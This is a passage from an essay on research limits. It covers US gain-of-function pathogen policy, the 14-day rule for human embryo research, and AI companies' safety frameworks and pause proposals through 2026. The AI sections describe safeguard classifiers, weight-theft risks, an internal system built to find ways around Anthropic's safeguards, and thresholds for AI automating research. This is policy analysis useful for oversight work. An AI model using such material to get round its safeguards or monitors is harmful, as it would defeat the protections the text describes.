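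In May 2024 the White House announced a broader system. The new system would put more studies through special review, but it was narrower than an earlier proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024, reposted from *Science*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects.

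On 5 May 2025, the day before that system was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. He told agencies to suspend funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a germ dangerous new properties, and to write a new policy within 120 days. The deadline passed without one, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. Meanwhile NIH had paused dozens of other projects. The Chinese magazine 科技导报 (2026) puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were on antibodies and had no direct link to pathogens.

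The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments on any biological agent if they carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include enhancing an agent's harmful effects, making it easier to transmit, helping it escape immunity or treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and reviving an extinct agent. The first of these covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. NIH's notice to researchers, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy* (2026), described the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

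The seven outcomes closely follow the list that officials drew up in 2012 to decide which experiments needed review. That list applied to 15 agents and led to closer review, whereas the current one applies to all agents and can lead to a ban.

Scientists must declare in writing whether their work might qualify. An independent federal board then examines the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The ban does not cover work done without federal money, and stopping that work would take a new law, according to the policy. Institutions that take federal funds must still report such work each year. Designing a dangerous agent purely on a computer is also allowed, unless a listed foreign country or institution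 is involved.

Lipsitch said that agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. For example, virologists often adapt a virus to mice to test a drug, which changes the hosts the virus can infect. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on a judgement about harm to society, and the policy gives no numbers for making it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would hamper responses to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

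NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the review board exists and agencies have issued guidance. One part of the policy sets a 120-day deadline for this, which passed on 17 November, and another sets a 180-day deadline, which falls in January 2027. A week after the first deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed no such guidance from NIH and described the projects as paused.

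### Why only one pause led to a lasting system

Biologists disagreed about the danger in 1974 as well, but they could find out who was right. They feared an accidental by-product of ordinary research, so they could use weakened bacteria, test them on mice and relax the rules if nothing happened. In the flu experiments, researchers are trying to make the dangerous virus. Nobody can ethically test whether it would spread among people, and a virus too weak to be dangerous may not answer the researchers' question.

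The estimates have therefore stayed far apart. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that a laboratory working on such a flu virus had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would do so less than once in 33 billion years. Their lower estimate is more than three million times his. The flu researchers and their critics lacked the agreement that a grading system needs about which experiments are riskier and by how much.

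The pauses also differed in how they were meant to end. Berg and his colleagues tied theirs to an attempt to evaluate the hazards and asked for a meeting within months. At that meeting, scientists replaced the pause with containment levels that could be lowered as evidence arrived. In 2012 the flu researchers set a length for their pause but no test for when it was safe to resume. The funding pause of 2014 ended when officials had finished a review procedure, and the one that began in 2025 will end the same way. Neither procedure resolved the dispute about risk, so each new scare or change of president has reopened it. The 2024 policy replaced those of 2012, 2014 and 2017, and the 2026 policy replaced the 2024 one.

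The federal government controlled the funding in both cases, so that control alone does not explain why they turned out differently. The cases also differed in who decided when to use it. In the 1970s NIH followed the advice of a committee that biologists had requested and trusted. Since 2014 the White House has usually acted first, often after an accident or a political fight, and scientists have had to work out afterwards what the order meant.

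The earlier limit also spread more easily beyond the United States. Scientists from many countries took part at Asilomar, and Britain set up a national committee in 1976 and later required researchers to notify the authorities of such work. The American pause of 2014 applied only to laboratories that took American funding. In 2013 a Chinese team had already made hybrids of H5N1 and human flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs. The 2026 policy forbids federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern. This keeps American money from contributing to accidents there, but the United States also gives up the influence that came with the funding.

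The recombinant DNA system was lucky that the danger turned out to be small, which its admirers tend to overlook. Most of the original restrictions were gone within about seven years, although the procedures lasted for half a century. Nobody knows how well scientists would have kept to the rules if the mouse tests had revealed a serious danger and a profitable new industry had been required to use P4 laboratories permanently.

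### The complaint that scientists decided alone

Senator Edward Kennedy praised the biologists' caution in 1975 but thought it inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had chosen the participants and limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have argued ever since that this replaced the question of whether society wanted the technology with a technical question about containment, which biologists could answer by themselves.

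Berg later defended the narrow agenda, arguing that four days were barely enough to agree on safety and that the participants would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also discussed weapons and human genetics. The public got a say afterwards. From 1978 NIH required outside members on the university committees and added more non-scientists to the national one. In Cambridge, the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work in the summer of 1976 and asked a board of residents to examine it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Ordinary citizens could evidently handle the subject, which supports the critics, but they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar.

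The defence is weaker on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention banned them when it came into force a month after the meeting, but the Soviet Union was secretly adopting the new genetic techniques for its weapons programme. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, though a session on weapons would hardly have stopped a secret state project. But it might have prompted governments to think earlier about how a hostile reader could use published research. The United States did not set up a standing advisory board on that problem until 2004, thirty years after Berg's letter.

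## The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

Biologists largely wrote their own rules on recombinant DNA, but for human embryos, governments turned to committees chaired by non-scientists, a lawyer in the United States and the philosopher Mary Warnock in Britain. Both committees consulted widely and read hundreds of letters from the public, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. The American committee in 1979 and the British one in 1984 both concluded that no laboratory should keep a human embryo growing for more than 14 days after fertilisation. British law stops the work sooner if the primitive streak, a groove marking the line along which the body will form, appears before then.

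The limit has lasted for more than forty years without a known breach, but for most of that time nobody could have broken it, because embryos survived for only about a week outside the body.

### Why the committees chose day 14

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. IVF creates embryos in a dish, so researchers could now study them there. In *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the US Ethics Advisory Board held that an embryo deserves profound respect but not necessarily all the rights of a person. It accepted research on embryos up to 14 days old, roughly the age at which an embryo finishes implanting in the womb.

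On 9 November 1983, the sixteen-member Warnock Committee chose the primitive streak as the basis for the limit, according to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019). The streak appears at about day 15, when the embryo's cells start to form the three layers that later become the organs. Before then an embryo can still split into twins or merge with another, so it is hard to regard it as a particular individual. The nervous system begins to develop at around day 17, so stopping at day 14 also leaves a margin before any possible sensation. People who disagreed about why embryos matter could therefore accept the same limit. Accounts differ on which reason mattered most. *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet*, a prize essay, puts the nervous system first, while *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*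 stresses the end of twinning.

Warnock wanted a number because a law needs certainty. An inspector can check dates in a laboratory's records, whereas recognising a primitive streak takes a microscope and some judgement. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." She denied choosing the number arbitrarily, but biology alone did not require 14 rather than 13 or 15.

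| Days after fertilisation | Stage of development | Place in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | The embryo begins to implant | Practical limit of culture until 2016 |
| 12 to 13 | Implantation is nearly complete | Reached in the 2016 experiments |
| 14 to 15 | The primitive streak appears | Present legal limit |
| About 28 | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, is closing | Limit the British regulator proposed in 2024 |
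| 30 | The last stages of closure should be over | Limit a British ethics council proposed in 2026 |
| 56 | Most major organs have formed | An option the council considered |

### How the limit became law

The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended making it a crime to keep or study a live embryo beyond 14 days. Researchers would need a licence for each project and would have to state in advance how many days they would keep the embryos. Inspectors would check their records.

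Many members of Parliament wanted no embryo research at all. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned it, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later the Commons voted 364 to 193 to let research continue under the Warnock rules. The limit thus helped protect scientists from a complete ban in return for accepting it.

Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The original Act presumed that the streak appeared no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm were mixed, not counting any time in storage. Breaking the rule can bring up to ten years in prison, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

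The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has a manageable job. The council counted 18 licensed projects using live embryos, and patients donated only 675 embryos to research in 2019. Laboratories cannot multiply embryos as they can bacteria, so nearly every embryo has to come from a patient through a fertility clinic. Inspectors can compare the clinic's records with the laboratory's.

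Almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has adopted some version of the limit, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. Canada and Australia made it law, while China relied on official ethical guidelines. The United States has no federal law setting the limit. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so American researchers work with private or state money. They have generally followed professional guidelines. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many institutions and journals use, prohibited work beyond 14 days until 2021.

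### What the limit cost before and after 2016

Greely's *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022) calls the matter "truly academic" for most of the rule's history, because nobody could keep embryos alive beyond about seven days. This period therefore reveals little about how limits are kept. In the payoff model, restraint can hold when δ ≥ (T−C)/(T−R), where T−C is a party's initial gain from crossing the limit. A laboratory that could not reach day 14 gained nothing by trying to pass it, so T equalled C and the condition became δ ≥ 0, which even a researcher with no concern for the future would meet.

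In 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York, nearly doubled the time that human embryos could be grown in a dish. The embryos attached to the dish and kept organising their cells without any tissue from a mother. The teams reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. British law required the Cambridge team to stop. The New York team also stopped, out of respect for what was by then an international norm, although no federal law required it to.

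The limit may still prevent less research than its critics suggest. The embryos grown in 2016 did not develop entirely normally, though culture methods have improved since. Researchers have kept monkey embryos alive for about 27 days, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cautions that the same methods might not work for human ones. It found no study that had grown a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where that might be legal. Yet in a separate briefing of June 2026, the council wrote that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, not because their techniques fail. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity that favours an extension, says the limit also deters projects that merely approach day 14, because they have more trouble getting permission and funding.

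### From 14 days towards 30

The campaign to extend the limit began almost as soon as researchers came close to reaching it. According to PET's *proposal to extend 14 day limit on human embryo research*, its December 2016 conference was to include a proposal for an extension, months after the Cambridge result.

In 2021 the ISSCR removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country, after which specialist committees could consider individual projects if local law and public opinion allowed them. The change could not make longer experiments legal in Britain or anywhere else with a statutory limit.

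The Dutch Health Council favoured a 28-day limit in 2023, and the HFEA did the same in November 2024. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* explains that researchers would have to justify each project that went past day 14 and keep the embryos only as long as needed to answer their question. Some opponents wanted scientists to finish studying the first 14 days before asking for more. The HFEA replied that studying later embryos would teach them different things, such as how congenital diseases begin.

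The argument for 28 days is that researchers need embryos up to about four weeks old, because tissue from that period is very scarce. After that, they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions. Greely defends a limit of four or five weeks for this reason, and says he does not base it mainly on the embryo's level of development. The 14-day limit was tied to the primitive streak, which at least offered a reason to think that the embryo's moral status changed.

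On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further and recommended 30 days, to help researchers observe the end of neural tube closure. Every project past day 14 would have its own limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. The council also considered 56 days but found less public support for it, according to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*.

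The evidence of public support for 30 days is weaker than the recommendation might suggest. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes the consultation behind it, which involved more than 200 people. Most wanted a fixed legal limit and thought research must stop before an embryo could feel pain. But participants disagreed about where to set the limit, and the organisers did not ask them to vote. Only Parliament can change the law, and so far it has not.

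### Embryo models that the law did not foresee

Researchers can now study later stages of development without using an embryo. They place human stem cells in conditions where the cells organise themselves into a structure resembling part or all of an embryo. Some of these structures, called gastruloids, resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, but generally lack the region where the brain forms and the tissues needed for implantation.

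The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* fits such models badly. Its 14 days now run from the start of the process that created the embryo, but counting days in the dish would not help much with a model. In 2023, for example, a team led by Jacob Hanna in Israel grew stem cells for eight days into a model that resembled a 14-day embryo. The ban on work after the primitive streak appears applies only if the structure is an embryo, and the current Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which does little to settle whether a model is one.

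Embryo models erode the limit because they let scientists learn more and more about development after day 14 without breaking the rule. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the limit. If the purpose is to protect beings that could become people, a crude model that could never develop into a baby does not undermine it. The problem grows as models become more complete, especially if one could develop the capacity to feel pain.

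Embryo models might also relieve the pressure to extend the limit, much as laboratory substitutes helped nuclear powers to stop testing. But scientists need to compare a model with real embryos to judge how closely it resembles a 20-day embryo. Old preserved specimens show anatomy but not living development, so better models may increase the demand to grow real embryos past day 14.

Guidelines have changed faster than the law. In 2021 the ISSCR required specialist review for the most complete embryo models and allowed researchers to keep them only as long as the experiment needed. In 2025 it extended oversight to all three-dimensional models and required each project to have a defined endpoint. Its guidelines ban placing a model in a womb or growing one to the point where it might survive as a baby. Researchers who follow a voluntary British code from 2024 also have to justify how long they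 will grow each model.

Treating every model as an embryo would close the gap, but it would severely restrict research. The Nuffield Council says a similar reading of the law has effectively halted such research in Australia. It would prefer Parliament to state that models are not embryos and to ban their use for reproduction. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework from the biologist Naomi Moris and her colleagues. Identifying morally relevant features is harder than counting 14 days, and inspectors would have to agree on how to recognise them.

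### Did the limit work, or was it merely untested?

The rule's admirers consider it a rare success in science policy. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, credits the rule's clarity, its stability and the public trust it created. Sarah Devaney, who chaired the Nuffield review, also thinks an upper limit did a great deal for public trust. On this view, events since 2016 support the rule, because scientists who wanted to grow embryos past 14 days argued for changing the law instead of ignoring it.

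Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is much less impressed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she points out that the ban hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they might be able to grow embryos past 14 days. She wonders whether the limit was ever more than a symbol of what the public would accept. She also objects that the public hears about the benefits of research beyond 14 days from the scientists who stand to gain from it.

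Smajdor is right about the years before 2016, which provide almost no evidence of whether scientists would give up something they wanted. The history of recombinant DNA also supports her argument. NIH relaxed its guidelines after experiments had shown that the danger was smaller than biologists had feared. No comparable discovery has shown that a 20-day embryo matters less than people thought in 1984. The main change since then is in what scientists could learn from one.

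The ten years since 2016 count slightly in the rule's favour. As with recombinant DNA, nobody could publish forbidden work, such as a study of a 16-day embryo, without admitting a breach. The clear 14-day limit therefore made cheating unattractive even to scientists who did not care about public trust. A laboratory that secretly reached day 16 would also have gained no lasting advantage over the others. A promise not to build an AI model that is still out of reach would be just as easy to make, but harder to keep once the model could be built, because a company could profit from it without publishing anything about it.

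Setting the limit early still had one benefit. When scientists came close to day 14, a law, a regulator and a widely accepted limit were already in place, and those who wanted to go further had to make their case in public. If Parliament accepts 30 days, the new limit will again be longer than any laboratory has grown a human embryo, and it may restrict researchers little for some years.

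## AI companies' own safety thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Parliament adopted the 14-day limit long before any laboratory could reach it, but the first widely known proposal to limit AI training applied to work that developers were about to do. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, an American nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

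No laboratory paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept developing GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

The letter gave developers little to agree on. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so its rivals could not be sure which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody had a way to check. The signatories hoped laboratories would use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, but they set no test for when training could safely resume.

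### How a company safety framework works

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would keep developing models until its own tests showed that one was becoming dangerous. If a model reached a trigger threshold, Anthropic would stop unless stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Such a model would need better protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

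Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the containment levels of biological laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about such models.

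The tests had to be frequent enough that a model could not cross a threshold unnoticed between them. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts an improvement in methods as if it were extra training compute. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase away. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

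This proved hard to carry out. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one field it had not designed the tests to give the sixfold margin, because it could not predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and replaced the preset tests with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This change probably improved the assessments, but it made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had broken its own rule.

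The policy did lead to one large change in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with the model Claude Opus 4, without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to adopt, so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that they did not significantly affect the risk.

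### The Seoul commitments and other companies' frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below. A simpler version from April 2025 requires safeguards before release for models with high capability, and also during development for those with critical capability.

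Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" and planned tests to detect when a model was approaching one. If safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had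 published such frameworks by early 2026.

As written, the Seoul commitments came close to a shared development threshold, since rival companies all made the same promise. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could both honour the commitments while setting them at very different capabilities. Each company also tested its own models and decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, and the commitments included no inspections or penalties.

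### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

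| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if safeguards cannot keep risks acceptable | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Safeguards for later models | Set out for two levels ahead | Set out for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry |
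| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic has contained the risks | Threshold removed |
| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | A higher safety level | Company safety projects, with stronger safeguards recommended to the industry |

Anthropic's models had been approaching its threshold for entry-level research work. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

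Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, in which it estimates the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the explanation depends heavily on the risk that rivals create anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

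The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic does not consider hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goals evidently lead to real work, but Anthropic sets them, decides whether it has met them, and does not promise to stop if it misses one.

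### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises are in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to delay development and deployment in two situations.

In one, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

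In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then delay its highly capable models until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

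Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is level with Anthropic or ahead of it, or when Anthropic cannot tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. A race is most dangerous in these circumstances. Since April 2026 the policy has also included the statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves it free to stop but does not oblige it to. Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

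Both promises also depend on the meaning of "highly capable", which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and expects the trend to lead to even faster progress. For example, if compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

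In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than speed up. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Small differences in measurement matter here. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unpublished data and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. With the numbers above, that would be a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

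On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, judging by what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the general direction of the company's research. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a delay, because Anthropic would also need the evidence about its competitors.

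### Clauses about rivals in other frameworks

Anthropic had allowed for exceptions from the start, and other companies later wrote similar ones.

| Framework | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions as an emergency measure |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to regulate |
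| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt the framework's measures itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own requirements, under several conditions |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the measures might depend on what others did.

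Even OpenAI's conditions tie its safeguards to those of the least careful rival. If one company released a model with almost no protection, the others could each weaken their safeguards considerably and still be more careful than that company. A company with such a clause might never use it. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, American law no longer barred the United States from testing, but the country did not resume testing.

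Version 3.0 also made weaker safeguards the default when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

If every frontier developer copied Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, the promise might help preserve strong safeguards but could not create them. A company that fell short while the others had strong safeguards would have to delay until it caught up. But if no company had strong safeguards, none would have to stop, since each could point to the others.

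### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the change was the pace of its rivals. It argued that if it stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would lead the field, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic's own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

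The third reason was that no company could carry out some of the measures alone. RAND, an American research institute, has described a level of security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and considers it currently impossible to achieve without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

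Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, the company has a reason to find that it has not crossed it. What happened in November is consistent with this. Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of forecasts alone, once doing so no longer meant an automatic pause. However, it made the declaration in a prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, so it had another reason to be candid.

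The sharpest criticism was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He asked how far the company had broken promises and how far it had benefited from people who acted on them. For example, a researcher who joined because of the promise to pause cannot take back the years already spent working there.

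Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, replied to such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. His defence fits the versions from October 2024 onwards better than the original. The 2023 exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor bringing on a global catastrophe, which few readers would have taken to include ordinary competition with OpenAI or Google. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

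They were themselves less troubled by the removal of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they still saw a loss, because a pause would have been costly enough to show governments that Anthropic believed its own warnings. They thought a report admitting high risks would not have the same effect if the company carried on. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return, and argued that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation.

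### One company's promise and a limit among rivals

The Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to holding back if its safeguards fell behind its models, even if rivals went on, which was the worst outcome in the earlier payoff table. Anthropic kept the promise while doing so was manageable. The ASL-3 safeguards took a lot of work, but Anthropic says their cost was reasonable, and it released Opus 4 without having to stop. It withdrew the promise when it could foresee safeguards that might force it to stop while others continued. This suggests that a company will accept a moderate burden to keep its own limit but will rewrite the limit before the burden becomes very large, especially when it needs nobody else's consent. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

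The episode is much weaker evidence about a limit that rivals keep together. Anthropic withdrew mainly because its competitors had not bound themselves, and a mutual limit would remove that reason if the parties could verify compliance. The Seoul commitments did not test such a limit either, because the companies had no common threshold and no way to check one another. Ambiguous thresholds would still be a problem, because companies that cannot tell whether their own models have crossed a line will find it even harder to judge a rival's.

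Unilateral limits can be less durable than shared ones. Gorbachev's moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests collapsed, while the halt that both superpowers later joined has lasted, though by then further tests also mattered less to them.

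## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

On 4 June 2026, just over three months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone, Anthropic offered to pause alongside other developers. Two of its employees, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to stop or slow down if developers could verify that their rivals around the world had really done so. By December, the heads of several rival companies had also spoken in favour of slowing down, and six American companies had signed an accord on AI safety, but the companies had still not agreed on a limit.

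### From a conditional offer to a White House accord

Anthropic's conditions required several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, after agreeing on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Nobody had a way to check compliance, and Favaro and Clark admitted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The offer therefore required no action from Anthropic at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had observed SALT II on similar terms, but they could use satellites to check each other's compliance.

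The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of 28 July, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan. They asked for international work on the tools for slowing down, but not for any company to slow down yet, and signing carried no commitments. One policy analyst who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios.

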